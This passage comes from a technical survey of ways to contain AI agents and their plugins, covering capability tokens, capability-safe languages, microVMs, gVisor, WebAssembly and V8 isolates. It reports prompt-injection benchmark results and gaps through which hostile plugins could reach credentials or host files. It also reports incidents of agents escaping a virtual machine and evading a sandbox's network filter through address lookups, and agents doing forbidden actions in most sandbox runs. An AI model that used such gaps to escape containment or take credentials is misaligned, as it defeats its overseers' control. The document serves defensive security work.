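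An agent can delegate its permission to another agent under a fixed rule, in which the primed values belong to the new token and depth is the number of further delegations it allows:

```
action' = action     resource' = resource
budget' ≤ budget     expiry' ≤ expiry     depth' < depth
```

The gateway verifies every link in such a chain back to the original token. The rule is stricter than necessary in one respect. An AgentCap holder can reduce only the time, the number of calls and the depth, and cannot narrow the resource as a macaroon's holder can. A harness with an AgentCap token for a whole project could not derive one for a single file and would have to ask the policy engine for a new token.

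Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or tool result to divert the model. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and the researchers built 51 ordinary ones from them.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fall in tasks completed without an attack |
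|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

The reduction in attacks is large. The effect on ordinary work is harder to judge because the falls in the last column are only three and seven tasks out of 97, and two and one out of 51. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the benchmark's own tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the test and included no rules against particular attacks, but people writing a policy for real work could not foresee the tasks as well, so their policy would probably refuse more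 legitimate calls.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were meant only to produce a misleading text reply, which a gate on tools can't stop. Others used tool arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

Issuing and verifying tokens is fast. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify it. Together that is about 0.15 milliseconds per call, far less than a model takes to propose the call.

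### Portico: permissions that end with the subtask

AgentCap's 30-second expiry is a guess at how long a payment should take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system for coding agents that instead ends a permission when the work that justified it is finished. Portico uses server-held handles.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. A contract written beforehand gives the agent access to the first file, its test file and the test command, and lists the second file as available on request. When the agent requests the second file, Portico issues handles for reading and writing it. Once the tests pass, Portico removes those handles from the model's list of available actions and rejects any attempt to reuse them. The agent still has the file's name but can't open the file without a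 new grant.

A request from the model can only select a rule already in the contract, so the model can't extend a permission by arguing for it. Portico also determines whether a subtask is complete from events, such as a test it launched or a person's approval, and ignores the model's own statements.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of the task. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, Portico rejected all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six other cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle for a file change, a change to the version history or a network request. Portico blocked all six, and the version without revocation carried out all six.

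These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. They also show that a permission can be justified when the harness grants it and still be dangerous an hour later. A list of allowed files fixed at the start of a task can't address this problem.

Revocation can prevent agents from completing tasks. On tasks that often needed extra files, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. In a separate set of 42 runs on real Python projects, it completed 31, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some models did not ask for a new one.

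### A token for the formatter

With AgentCap's fields, and a limit on delegation, the harness could issue the formatter the following token after an edit.

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A random number | The harness can revoke this token alone |
| Holder | The formatter's process and a hash of the plugin's code | An update gets no token until someone approves it |
| Session | The current one | The token is useless tomorrow |
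| Action | Read the file and replace its contents | The formatter can't delete or run the file |
| Resource | The edited file, after the gate has followed any links | A misleading link can't redirect the write |
| Purpose | Formatting after an edit | The audit log shows why the harness issued the token |
| Time of issue | The moment the edit finished | The formatter has no access before then |
| Expiry | Ten seconds later, or when the formatter exits | A leftover background process loses access |
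| Calls allowed | One read and one write | The formatter can't keep watching the file |
| Required earlier step | A successful edit of the same file | The plugin can't obtain tokens at will |
| Forbidden combination | Any network permission | The plugin can't send the source code away |
| Trust score | The plugin's current score | Repeated requests for other files lead to suspension |
| Further delegation | None | The plugin can't pass its access on |
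| Audit record | The entry for this decision | A reviewer can trace the change |

The expiry combines AgentCap's time limit with Portico's practice of ending access when the work ends. It would also be useful to add a hash of the file's contents to the formatter's token. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) does something similar, tying a token to a hash of the state for which the system approved the action. The gate could then refuse a write if the agent had edited the file again since the token was issued, so the formatter wouldn't overwrite newer work.

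The formatter also has to read its own program files and the project's style settings, so it would need a second, read-only token. But neither token would cover the SSH key or the cloud credentials.

The formatter could still misuse the one write it is allowed, because the token controls which file the plugin changes but not what it puts there. It could insert a malicious line of code into the source file, and that line would run with the developer's rights the next time someone ran the program.

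### Permission for a tool and permission for a value

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, criticises agent frameworks for a similar gap. An application may let an agent use a refund tool without checking whether a particular refund, for that amount and to that account, is acceptable. If the framework accepts whatever values the model supplies, the model in effect authorises its own request.

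Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can use, but none checked the values in each call against a policy by default. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's standard path carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

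Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account was not on a list that the operator had written. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 more from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These are small tests by the gate's own author. They uncovered a mistake in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number".

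The criticism applies to permissions that name only a tool. A capability in Hardy's sense also names the resource, so a capability for the merchant's own account would also have stopped the payout. AgentCap comes closer by protecting chosen arguments, but some of the attacks that got past it used arguments its policy left unprotected. A token system is therefore only as precise as the policy someone writes for it.

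The gate could parse both the current file and the formatter's proposed text, and refuse any write that changes more than the program's layout. This check is possible because a formatter's job is easy to define. A plugin that repairs bugs has to change what a program does, and no such simple test would separate a repair from sabotage.

### Hostile code can bypass the gate

The most serious objection to tokens is that plugin code may never have to present one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume an attacker can't bypass the interface through which AgentCap observes tool calls. Santos-Grueiro excludes tools whose code bypasses Portico's interface, and Mellafe Zuvic's attacker controls the text a model reads but not the code. In all three evaluations, the untrusted party could act only by proposing a tool call.

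A hostile plugin runs its own code, so under the developer's account it can open the SSH key without going through the gate. If the gate is in the same process, the plugin may also be able to read the gate's signing key and issue tokens to itself. AgentCap's result of zero successful attacks with GPT-5.4 is evidence about deceived models, but very little evidence about hostile plugins.

The token therefore needs a boundary beneath it. The harness could run the formatter in a process that the operating system blocks from the network and from all of the developer's files. A gate in another process would check the token, open the file and pass its contents to the formatter. The formatter could then reach the file only through the gate, which is the complete mediation that the token systems depend on.

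Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that tokens are still worth having with such a boundary in place. In tasks that put tempting but forbidden resources within reach, agents in an ordinary sandbox did something forbidden in 86% of runs, compared with none under Portico. The same contract defined what Portico blocked and what counted as forbidden, so the zero is partly a result of the test's design. But the sandbox's failures illustrate a limit of boundaries that are set once. They have to include everything the task will need at any point, while tokens can change what is available from one step to the next.

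Remote services are an exception to the objection, because a cloud provider's servers are already behind a boundary. A plugin on the developer's machine can reach them only by sending a request, and the provider can check a token every time. A developer can keep the main cloud credential on another machine and give the harness a token for one deployment in the next five minutes. A hostile plugin could steal that token and misuse the deployment, but it could not take over the whole account. This works only if no copy of the main credential is on the developer's machine, because a plugin that found one could use it instead of the token.

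### Capability-safe languages

A programming language can also provide the missing boundary. In a capability-safe language, code can't forge a reference to a file and has no general command for opening files by name, so the developer has no other routes to find and guard.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built such a system, TACIT, with the programming language Scala 3. They require that code can't forge a capability or hide its use of one, and that capabilities control every effect that matters for safety. The exceptions are a few effects that the system confines while the code runs. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use, and rejects a program that breaks the rules before any of it runs. A restricted "safe mode" forbids features that would let code escape this tracking, such as unchecked type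 conversions and reflection, which finds parts of a program by name while it runs.

The compiler also controls how long access lasts. A program can open a directory for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry the access out of the block, for instance inside a function that would read a file later. Portico addresses the same problem by withdrawing handles, but TACIT catches it before the program starts.

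For the formatter, the language's most useful feature is that it can require a function to have no capabilities. The harness would read the source file, pass the text to the formatter and write the formatted text back. The formatter would need no token for the source file because it would never access the disk. The formatter could still return sabotaged code, so the harness would need to check the result.

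Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, in a project that contained secrets. They ran 131 trials per model with the secrets in a protected wrapper and 131 without it. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper, but without it Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Writing programs for TACIT did little harm to the models' ordinary work. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tool calls, and on software repair tasks MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

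*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by letting a model write parts of the agent program while it runs. The compiler checks each new piece as if a developer had written it at that point in the program, so the model has permission to use only the objects available there. If any part of the piece fails the check, none of it runs. In AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases, seven attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues caution that the protection depends on how tightly the developer limits the permissions, and that a deceived model can still misuse a permission it legitimately has.

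These experiments are closer to the plugin problem than AgentCap's because the untrusted party writes code, and both designs assume that it may be hostile. But the models that wrote the test code were solving tasks or responding to attacks, not looking for flaws in the compiler as a determined plugin author would. Scala's capability tracking is also still experimental.

A larger difficulty is that plugins already exist in other languages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend to Python, which most agent frameworks use. WebAssembly runtimes, however, apply a similar restriction to compiled code from several languages. Even a formatter rewritten in Scala would lose most of the protection if it started Prettier as a separate program, because the compiler can't check what another program does. TACIT can restrict which programs the code may start, but Odersky and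 colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

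## The case for virtual machines

A virtual machine would confine both Prettier and the formatter that starts it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own memory, disk and operating system, and every program that a plugin launches inside it stays inside. The plugin can be Python, JavaScript or compiled machine code, and nobody needs to read its code first.

Unlike a token system, a virtual machine doesn't need a complete list of permissions. The formatter can't reach the SSH key because nobody put the key in the machine, so the key's safety doesn't depend on a correct rule about SSH keys. The developer still has to choose which folders, network destinations and credentials to share, but that list is short. If the developer leaves out something the formatter needs, the formatter fails and the key stays safe.

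Cloud companies already run strangers' code in virtual machines. Amazon Web Services uses microVMs for its Lambda and Fargate services, as Prasakis notes. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes the same arrangement on platforms that host agents. Each agent gets its own kernel because containers on a shared kernel don't isolate customers from each other strongly enough.

### How a microVM confines the formatter

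The processor has a special mode for guest code, the software inside a virtual machine. In this mode, most of the guest's instructions run directly on the hardware. When the guest tries to do something that would affect the real machine, such as operating a disk, the processor pauses it and passes control to the hypervisor, the part of the host that manages virtual machines. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, a component of the kernel.

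Memory addresses go through two translations. The guest kernel maps each program's addresses to the virtual machine's memory, and the hypervisor's tables map that memory to real memory on the host. If the harness runs outside the virtual machine, those tables contain no entry for its memory, so the formatter has no address it can use to read it, even after taking over the guest kernel.

File access works similarly. When the formatter tries to open the SSH key, its request goes to the guest kernel, which can access only the virtual machine's disk and finds no such file. Gaining administrator rights in the guest doesn't help the formatter reach the key. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, gives the agent administrator rights inside the machine by design. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the isolation comes from the hypervisor boundary, not from separate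 privileges within the machine.

A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, sets up the guest's memory, starts its virtual processors and emulates its devices. To reach the host, hostile code has to escape this monitor or find a flaw in the hypervisor, so a small monitor is an advantage. Firecracker, which AWS built, has about 50,000 lines of code, according to *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of its research paper. Most of the code is in Rust, which prevents many common memory errors.

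Each emulated device is host code that processes input from the guest, so each could contain a flaw. Firecracker offers very few devices. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* lists a network card, a disk, a direct channel to the host (vsock), a source of random numbers, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. AWS left out graphics and direct access to the host's hardware. A filter and a launcher program, the jailer, also limit what the monitor can request from the host's kernel, so an attacker who took over the monitor would still have to get past those limits.

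A formatter in a sealed machine would be useless, so the host has to let some things through. Docker Sandboxes can share a project folder by passing file operations through to the host. The formatter then works on the developer's real files, and Docker's *Architecture* says that changes on either side appear instantly on the other. Docker does not follow symbolic links that point outside the shared folder, but if a file in the project has a hard link (a second name for the same file) elsewhere on the disk, the guest can read and change that file through the project.

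Network traffic passes through a proxy on the host. When a program in a Docker sandbox calls a model provider, it sends a placeholder instead of the login key. The proxy checks that the network policy allows the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The key never enters the virtual machine, so the formatter can't steal it, but the formatter may still be able to use it by sending its own request with the placeholder.

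The proxy is necessary because a separate kernel protects the host but not the data inside the guest. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host from the one between the sandbox and the internet. A hostile formatter that can't leave the virtual machine can still upload the source code to any destination the policy allows. Docker warns that its default list of allowed destinations includes broad entries such as every address under googleapis.com, which covers many services unrelated to AI.

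*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a design that is stricter on both counts. It gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM and copies the project onto a virtual disk, leaving out the version history and files that usually hold credentials. The job's changes come back as a patch, and a program on the host decides on each file before writing it. The microVM has no network card and connects to the host only through three channels, which carry commands, outgoing web traffic and start-up settings.

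The host also looks up every internet address for the guest. Ghosh cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through address lookups that the network filter did not cover. Tracekit Box removes that route but doesn't check what the guest sends to an allowed destination, and some destinations can pass data on to others.

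### Containers and gVisor

Because containers share the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, reduces this exposure by adding a second kernel in software, called Sentry. *Caging the Agents* (2026) explains that Sentry runs as an ordinary program, intercepts every request from the container and controls the container's access to the host. A hostile plugin would usually have to defeat Sentry before it could attack the host's kernel. Perot and Chen (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* that an administrator inside a gVisor sandbox has no administrator rights on the host. In this respect gVisor resembles a microVM, but its boundary is software that has to reproduce much of the Linux kernel's large interface. A microVM's boundary has hardware support and a simpler interface, which Firecracker's designers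 considered its most compelling security benefit.

### The whole harness in a virtual machine

A boundary protects only what it separates from the plugin, so the developer has to decide which programs go inside. The easiest choice is to put everything inside. Docker (2026) published instructions for running all of OpenClaw in a sandbox, including the Gateway and therefore its plugins. OpenClaw can then read and write only the workspace it receives, and a proxy supplies the keys for model providers.

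The formatter can no longer open the developer's SSH key file, but it may still use the key. By default, Docker forwards the SSH agent, a helper program that holds keys and signs login requests for other programs. The key stays on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. If the network policy allows the connection, a hostile formatter could log in to the developer's servers while the sandbox runs. The developer can prevent this by turning off agent forwarding.

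The formatter also shares the virtual machine with the Gateway's secrets. Perot and Chen ran OpenClaw and another agent, PicoClaw, in separate gVisor sandboxes. The configuration file they mounted into OpenClaw's sandbox contained the agent's password for a chat server, and PicoClaw's configuration contained a GitHub access token. Each agent needs its secret to do its work, but a formatting plugin in the same sandbox could probably read it too.

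A writable shared folder can let code inside a virtual machine affect the host later, because some files in a project run automatically during ordinary work. Docker's list of these files includes build files, editor tasks and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at events such as a commit. It also includes the settings of Claude Code and Codex, which can define new agent hooks. A hostile formatter could change one of these files inside the virtual machine, and the change would take effect on the host the next time the developer committed or built the project there.

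Docker advises developers to review such changes as they would a contribution from a stranger, and notes that Git hooks don't show up in the usual list of changes. Its clone mode prevents the agent from changing the project directly by mounting it read-only and giving the agent a private copy, from which the developer fetches the results. The formatter can still read everything in the project folder, including a password file that the developer never committed to Git.

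A plugin that includes a tool server needs particular care because the server may run outside the microVM. Developers can register tool servers with a gateway that Docker runs on the host, and a local server registered there also runs on the host, with the host's permissions. Docker tells users to treat such servers as trusted. If the formatting plugin included a local tool server and the developer registered it this way, the plugin's hook would run in the microVM and its server would run on the host.

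Deleting the virtual machine removes any background process or altered program that the formatter left inside. In Docker Sandboxes, installed packages and other files remain after the sandbox stops, until the developer deletes it. Tracekit Box discards changes outside the workspace at the end of each job.

### Only the agent's tools in a sandbox

According to OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed*, the agent's commands, file tools and optional browser run inside OpenClaw's own sandbox. The Gateway and its native plugins stay on the host, so the formatter can still open the SSH key and the cloud credentials.

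Stricter sandbox settings don't change this. The sandbox is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. When an operator turns it on, the standard container has no network, a read-only system disk and no special privileges, but these limits apply only to commands the model requests. Replacing the container with a microVM would put a stronger boundary around those commands but leave the formatter outside it.

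The plugin can also affect what happens inside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes hooks that rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs or add environment variables to a command. OpenClaw filters out several dangerous variables. The sandbox boundary therefore protects the Gateway from the tools but leaves the tools exposed to plugins.

None of this contradicts OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" and presents it as a way to limit damage when the model makes a mistake. The same reasoning applies to OpenClaw's cloud workers, which move a session's coding work to a temporary machine. The worker gets credentials that expire after ten minutes, but the long-term ones stay with the Gateway, where its plugins can reach them.

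Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar gap. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, explains that the sandbox applies to commands that the model runs through the Bash tool. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files still run with the user's rights. Anthropic warns that shell-command hooks run with full user permissions, which suggests that they are also outside the sandbox, though the guide doesn't discuss them.

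### Google's agent hooks

Google also isolates the agent's tools, but it runs hook scripts in the same remote sandbox. Google gives automatic formatting as an example of a hook that runs after a tool finishes. A hostile formatter could not reach the SSH key on the developer's laptop, but it could change the project files and use any secret the developer had copied into the sandbox.

Google warns that an agent that is allowed to write files or run commands can modify the hook settings and scripts in a writable workspace. A formatting script in the same container could presumably do the same, and so disable another hook that blocks dangerous commands. Google recommends loading the configuration from a read-only repository when users need strict protection against tampering.

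The network rules determine whether the formatter can send the project elsewhere. One of Google's examples permits a telemetry server and, through a wildcard, every other domain. The example illustrates how the proxy adds a login token, but a developer who copied it unchanged would let a hostile formatter upload the source code anywhere.

### One virtual machine per plugin

Giving the formatter its own virtual machine separates it from both the agent and the host. The harness could send the edited file's text over a vsock channel and receive the formatted text. The microVM would need no shared folder, network card or credentials. As with TACIT, the harness would still have to check the returned code for sabotage.

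Perot and Chen apply this idea to some of the components that Hermes uses. They wanted to add Camofox, a browser for agents, but allowed that it might contain malicious code, so they built it in a temporary gVisor sandbox and then ran it in a separate one. Camofox can be isolated this way because Hermes communicates with it over a network connection. An OpenClaw hook is designed to run in the Gateway's memory, so moving it into a sandbox would require a new channel between the hook and the Gateway.

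The table shows what a hostile formatter could reach in each placement, assuming the developer's laptop holds the SSH key and the cloud credentials.

| Placement | Project files | SSH key | Cloud credentials | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole harness in a microVM, with a writable shared folder | All, including files that later run on the host | Can't read it, but can use it if the host forwards its SSH agent | Can read them if the developer copies them in, or may be able to use them through the proxy | Allowed destinations |
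| Only OpenClaw's tools in its sandbox | All | Can read it | Can read them | Anything the host can reach |
| Google's hosted agent | All that the developer copies in | Only if the developer copies it in | Can read them if copied in, or may be able to use them through the proxy | Listed destinations |
| One microVM for the formatter, with no shared folder | Only the text that the harness sends | No access | No access | None |

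The narrowest placement also needs a separate kernel for each plugin and a machine that is ready after every edit, which adds to the time and memory it uses. A plugin with a larger job would need more channels, and the harness would have to limit what each one allows, so the developer would again need a list of permissions.

### The strength of the boundary

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that an AI model with strong hacking skills had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. In the passage Schneier quotes, Trail of Bits claims only that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough, because it exposes too much code to attack. Even a harmless feature such as a display, according to the same passage, gives an attacker more to exploit.

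That explanation supports the use of smaller machines. Firecracker has no display, and the formatter doesn't need one. Installing updates promptly also helps, because an attacker then needs a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A microVM with both measures might still have failed to contain the same model, but each makes an escape harder.

A virtual machine's implementation also matters more than its design. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that the company wrote a new monitor because Firecracker does not run natively on macOS or Windows. Docker claims that an agent that tries to escape "hits a wall", but the article reports no test of this, and outsiders have had less time to examine the new monitor than to examine Firecracker. Tracekit Box uses Firecracker, but its first version runs without the jailer.

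The host programs that serve the guest are also part of the boundary. A small set of emulated devices would not help if a flaw in the proxy let the guest run code on the host. Ghosh fed large numbers of malformed inputs to several parts of Tracekit Box, including the code that reads network addresses and patches. The tests produced nine findings, and the project fixed them all.

An ordinary malicious plugin is a weaker adversary than the model that Trail of Bits tested. A plugin usually contains fixed code, which can't study an unfamiliar machine and adapt to it as a capable agent can. The programs in the ClawHavoc campaign collected passwords and keys that they could already access, and HookPry's attacks succeeded in most runs without escaping a sandbox.

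This difference may shrink, because a plugin's author could use a capable model to find a flaw in advance and then include the attack in an update. The author would still need a working flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or a service on the host, and that flaw would stop working on every machine that installed the fix. The author would need only the path to the SSH key if the harness ran plugins as trusted code.

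## The case for isolated runtimes with granted functions

An isolated runtime provides both the isolation that capability tokens depend on and the list of what may cross the boundary that a virtual machine needs. It starts a plugin with no access to files, networks or other programs, and the harness then passes in the functions that the plugin may call. The plugin can affect the outside only through these host functions, so the list of functions sets both the boundary and the permissions.

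On this view, developers can have both narrow permissions and a strong boundary. The formatter would receive one function that returns the text of the file being edited and another that replaces that text. It would have no function for opening files by name, so it couldn't request the SSH key.

### How WebAssembly confines code

WebAssembly is a compact program format that many languages can compile to. A runtime such as Wasmtime or Wasmer translates the program into machine code and runs it, often inside the host application's process. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how these runtimes separate a program from its host.

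The program keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of bytes that the runtime sets aside for it. Every address in the program is a position within this block, and the runtime stops any access beyond the end. The harness's data lies outside the block, so the formatter has no address for it. A virtual machine enforces the same separation with the processor's memory tables, whereas WebAssembly relies on the runtime to generate correct code.

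WebAssembly has no instruction for calling the operating system's kernel. Instead, a program declares imports, which are functions the host must supply before the program can start. If an update to the formatter added an import for sending web requests and the harness had not granted that function, the new version would fail to load.

Most programs need to read files and check the clock, so runtimes provide a standard set of imports called WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface. The host opens chosen directories in advance and passes the program a reference to each, which is a capability in Hardy's sense. The program can open files only through these references, and the runtime checks that no path leads outside the directories.

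ClawHub's *Wasm Sandbox* documents an OpenClaw plugin that runs WebAssembly programs in this way. A user can map the host's `./data` folder to `/data` inside the sandbox, and the program can access only that folder. Without a mapping, it can't access any files, and it has no network access unless the user lists a destination. Because the sandbox is itself a plugin, it confines the programs it runs but not the other plugins in the Gateway.

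A program without access to files can still run forever. To prevent this, Wasmtime can give each program a supply of fuel that falls as it executes instructions, and stop it when the fuel runs out. The host can also limit memory and running time. One example in the OpenClaw plugin's documentation allows 30 seconds, 64 MiB of memory and one million units of fuel.

### V8 isolates and Node's vm module

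V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Node.js. An isolate is a separate instance of V8 with its own memory, and code in one isolate can't hold a reference to an object in another. JavaScript has no built-in way to open a file or a network connection, so the host environment has to provide those functions. A host that provides only a few of them gets much the same result as with WebAssembly, and the plugin's author can keep writing ordinary JavaScript.

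Node's vm module looks similar but is not a security boundary. It gives code a new set of global variables inside the same isolate, so the code shares memory with the rest of the application. Any object the application passes in keeps its links to the application's own objects, and hostile code can follow those links to Node's full set of functions. Node's documentation warns against using the module to run untrusted code.

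A separate JavaScript environment doesn't help if the host gives it powerful functions. OpenWA runs its plugins in Node worker threads, and its *Plugin Sandboxing* explains that a worker can still load Node's file functions and open network connections under OpenWA's user account. Each worker has a default memory limit of 256 MB, and OpenWA skips any hook that takes longer than five seconds. These limits protect OpenWA from a plugin that crashes or hangs, but they would not protect an SSH key from a hostile plugin.

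### Wassette and permission at the moment of use

Microsoft released Wassette in August 2025 to run third-party tools for AI agents. It is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so harnesses such as Claude Code can use it without changes. Each tool is a WebAssembly component, a program with a typed description of the functions it offers. In Microsoft's announcement, Wuyts (2025) gives the example of a component that takes a web address as text and returns either text or an error. Wassette translates these typed descriptions into the format in which models receive tools.

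In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks GitHub Copilot to summarise an article on one of the company's websites:

1. Copilot asks Wassette to load the component for fetching web pages, and the user confirms the source.
2. Wassette downloads and compiles the component, reads its description and attaches a default policy that grants no access.
3. Copilot asks the user to let the component contact the one domain that hosts the article.
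4. Once the user agrees, Wassette adds the domain to the component's policy.
5. Copilot calls the tool. Wassette starts the component with the permissions in its policy, runs the function and returns the page.

The policy is a short text file. A sample policy in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* lets a component read and write in a workspace folder, read one configuration file and contact one host. Users can revoke each permission separately. Unlike Portico's handles, Wassette's permissions remain after the task ends, and they survive a restart.

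The commands for granting permissions are also tools that the agent can call. The user stays in control only if the harness asks before running them, and a deceived model could request more access than the task needs. Microsoft's announcement advises users whose agent gets stuck to tell it "please fix the permission errors". A user who does that lets the model decide what to request.

Wassette runs tools that a model calls, not a harness's hooks. But one type of Claude Code hook calls a tool server, so a developer could probably use it to run a formatter in Wassette. GitPedia's *Wassette*, which copied the project's description in June 2026, lists version 0.4.0 from February as the latest release and repeats a warning that Wassette is not ready for production use.

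### EmDash and hooks behind a bridge

EmDash, a program for managing websites, runs plugins' hooks in a sandbox. Its maker, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, presents it as a successor to WordPress, whose plugins run in the same process as the rest of the site. In *Introducing EmDash*, Taylor and Kane attribute 96% of WordPress sites' security issues to plugins. A WordPress plugin can read the site's whole database, much as a native OpenClaw plugin can read whatever the Gateway has loaded.

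Taylor and Kane's sample plugin emails a site's editors when someone publishes a post. Its manifest, the file that describes the plugin, requests permission to read content and send email. EmDash's *The plugin manifest* explains that the list of permissions is empty by default. A plugin that wants network access must also name the hosts it will contact or explicitly request unrestricted access.

The administrator sees this list and has to approve it before installation. When someone saves a post, EmDash runs the plugin's hook in a V8 isolate that has no files, environment variables or direct network access. The isolate contains an object called `ctx`, whose functions only pass requests on. If the plugin calls the function for sending email, the request goes to a bridge in EmDash's main program, which checks the plugin's permissions before sending the message.

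This design limits what a malicious update of the kind HookPry used can do. According to EmDash's *Capabilities and security*, an update that requests more access doesn't take effect until the administrator approves it. An update that changes only the code runs with the permissions the plugin already had. However, administrators may approve requests carelessly. Zorz (2026), in *Cloudflare's EmDash 1.0 makes sandboxed plugins ask for access first*, compares the approval to the permission prompts on a phone, which people often accept without reading.

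EmDash's protection also depends on where the site runs. At first the sandbox worked only on Cloudflare's platform. *feat* (BenjaminPrice, 2026), a code change that EmDash merged in May 2026, extended it to ordinary Node.js servers by running the isolates in a separate process. In the Node.js version, each plugin presents a signed token to the bridge, so the design combines an isolated runtime with capability tokens. This version doesn't enforce most of the resource limits that Cloudflare's platform does.

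| Limit on each call | Cloudflare's platform | Node.js server |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 50 milliseconds | Not enforced |
| Outgoing requests | 10 | Not enforced |
| Memory | About 128 MB | Not enforced |
| Elapsed time | 30 seconds | Enforced |

Cloudflare's platform shuts down the isolate of a plugin that uses too much processor time. The limit on elapsed time is weaker because, according to EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox*, EmDash only stops waiting for the call to finish. The plugin's code may keep running, as it can after a timeout in Hermes.

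EmDash also lists what its sandbox does not enforce. It doesn't control how a plugin uses a permission, so a plugin with permission to write content can edit any content on the site. If the sandbox is missing and the operator moves a plugin into the main process, the plugin can read environment variables and use the network directly. The sandbox also doesn't hide a plugin's data from the person who runs the server, who can see logs, stored data and timing.

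Cloudflare's *EmDash 1.0* (2026) announced the first stable version of EmDash on 28 September. Its plugin registry checks publishers' signatures, but Zorz points out that a hijacked account could produce those too. Cloudflare designed the registry so that nobody can remove a plugin centrally. Moderators can hide the details of a malicious plugin in EmDash's own catalogue, but the release stays published.

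### Credentials at the boundary

A host function can let a plugin use a credential without revealing its value, as Docker's proxy does. IronClaw, an agent from NEAR AI, does this for tools that run as WebAssembly programs.

The documentation page *wasm sandbox* describes how the host handles a tool's web requests. When the tool asks the host to send a request, the host checks that the address is on the tool's list of permitted destinations and that the tool may use the credential. The host then decrypts the credential in its own memory, adds it to the request and sends the request. Before passing the response to the tool, the host scans it for secrets, in case the server has repeated the credential.

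These rules are narrower than Docker's proxy rules. IronClaw can restrict a tool to one host, to addresses under a certain path and to certain kinds of request, and an empty list blocks everything. A hostile tool can still misuse the credential within those limits, for instance by deploying a sabotaged program. The scan looks for patterns, so it may miss a secret in an unfamiliar form.

IronClaw 0.22.0 also denies these tools WASI's file functions and instead offers a host function for reading the workspace. It starts a new instance for every call, so a tool can't leave anything in memory for the next call. These protections apply to tools, but IronClaw's overview lists hooks as a separate module, so hooks may not run under the same restrictions.

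Osaurus, an application for running agents on Macs, takes the same approach with stronger isolation. Its agents and their plugins run in a Linux virtual machine, and a bridge lets them call a short list of host functions, such as searching an agent's memory or sending a question to a model. Osaurus' *Sandbox Internals* explains that the host creates a random token for each agent and stores it where only that agent's Linux user can read it. The bridge identifies the agent by its token and ignores any name the caller supplies, so one agent can't read another's memories. Osaurus revokes the tokens when the virtual machine stops.

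The tokens separate agents but not the plugins within one agent. The bridge accepts whatever plugin name a request carries, and Osaurus acknowledges that this is not a security boundary between plugins. The bridge also gives the plugin the value of a secret, which IronClaw would keep on the host. A hostile formatter could therefore probably read a secret that the developer had stored for a different plugin of the same agent. Osaurus removes known secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but the plugin has already received them by then.

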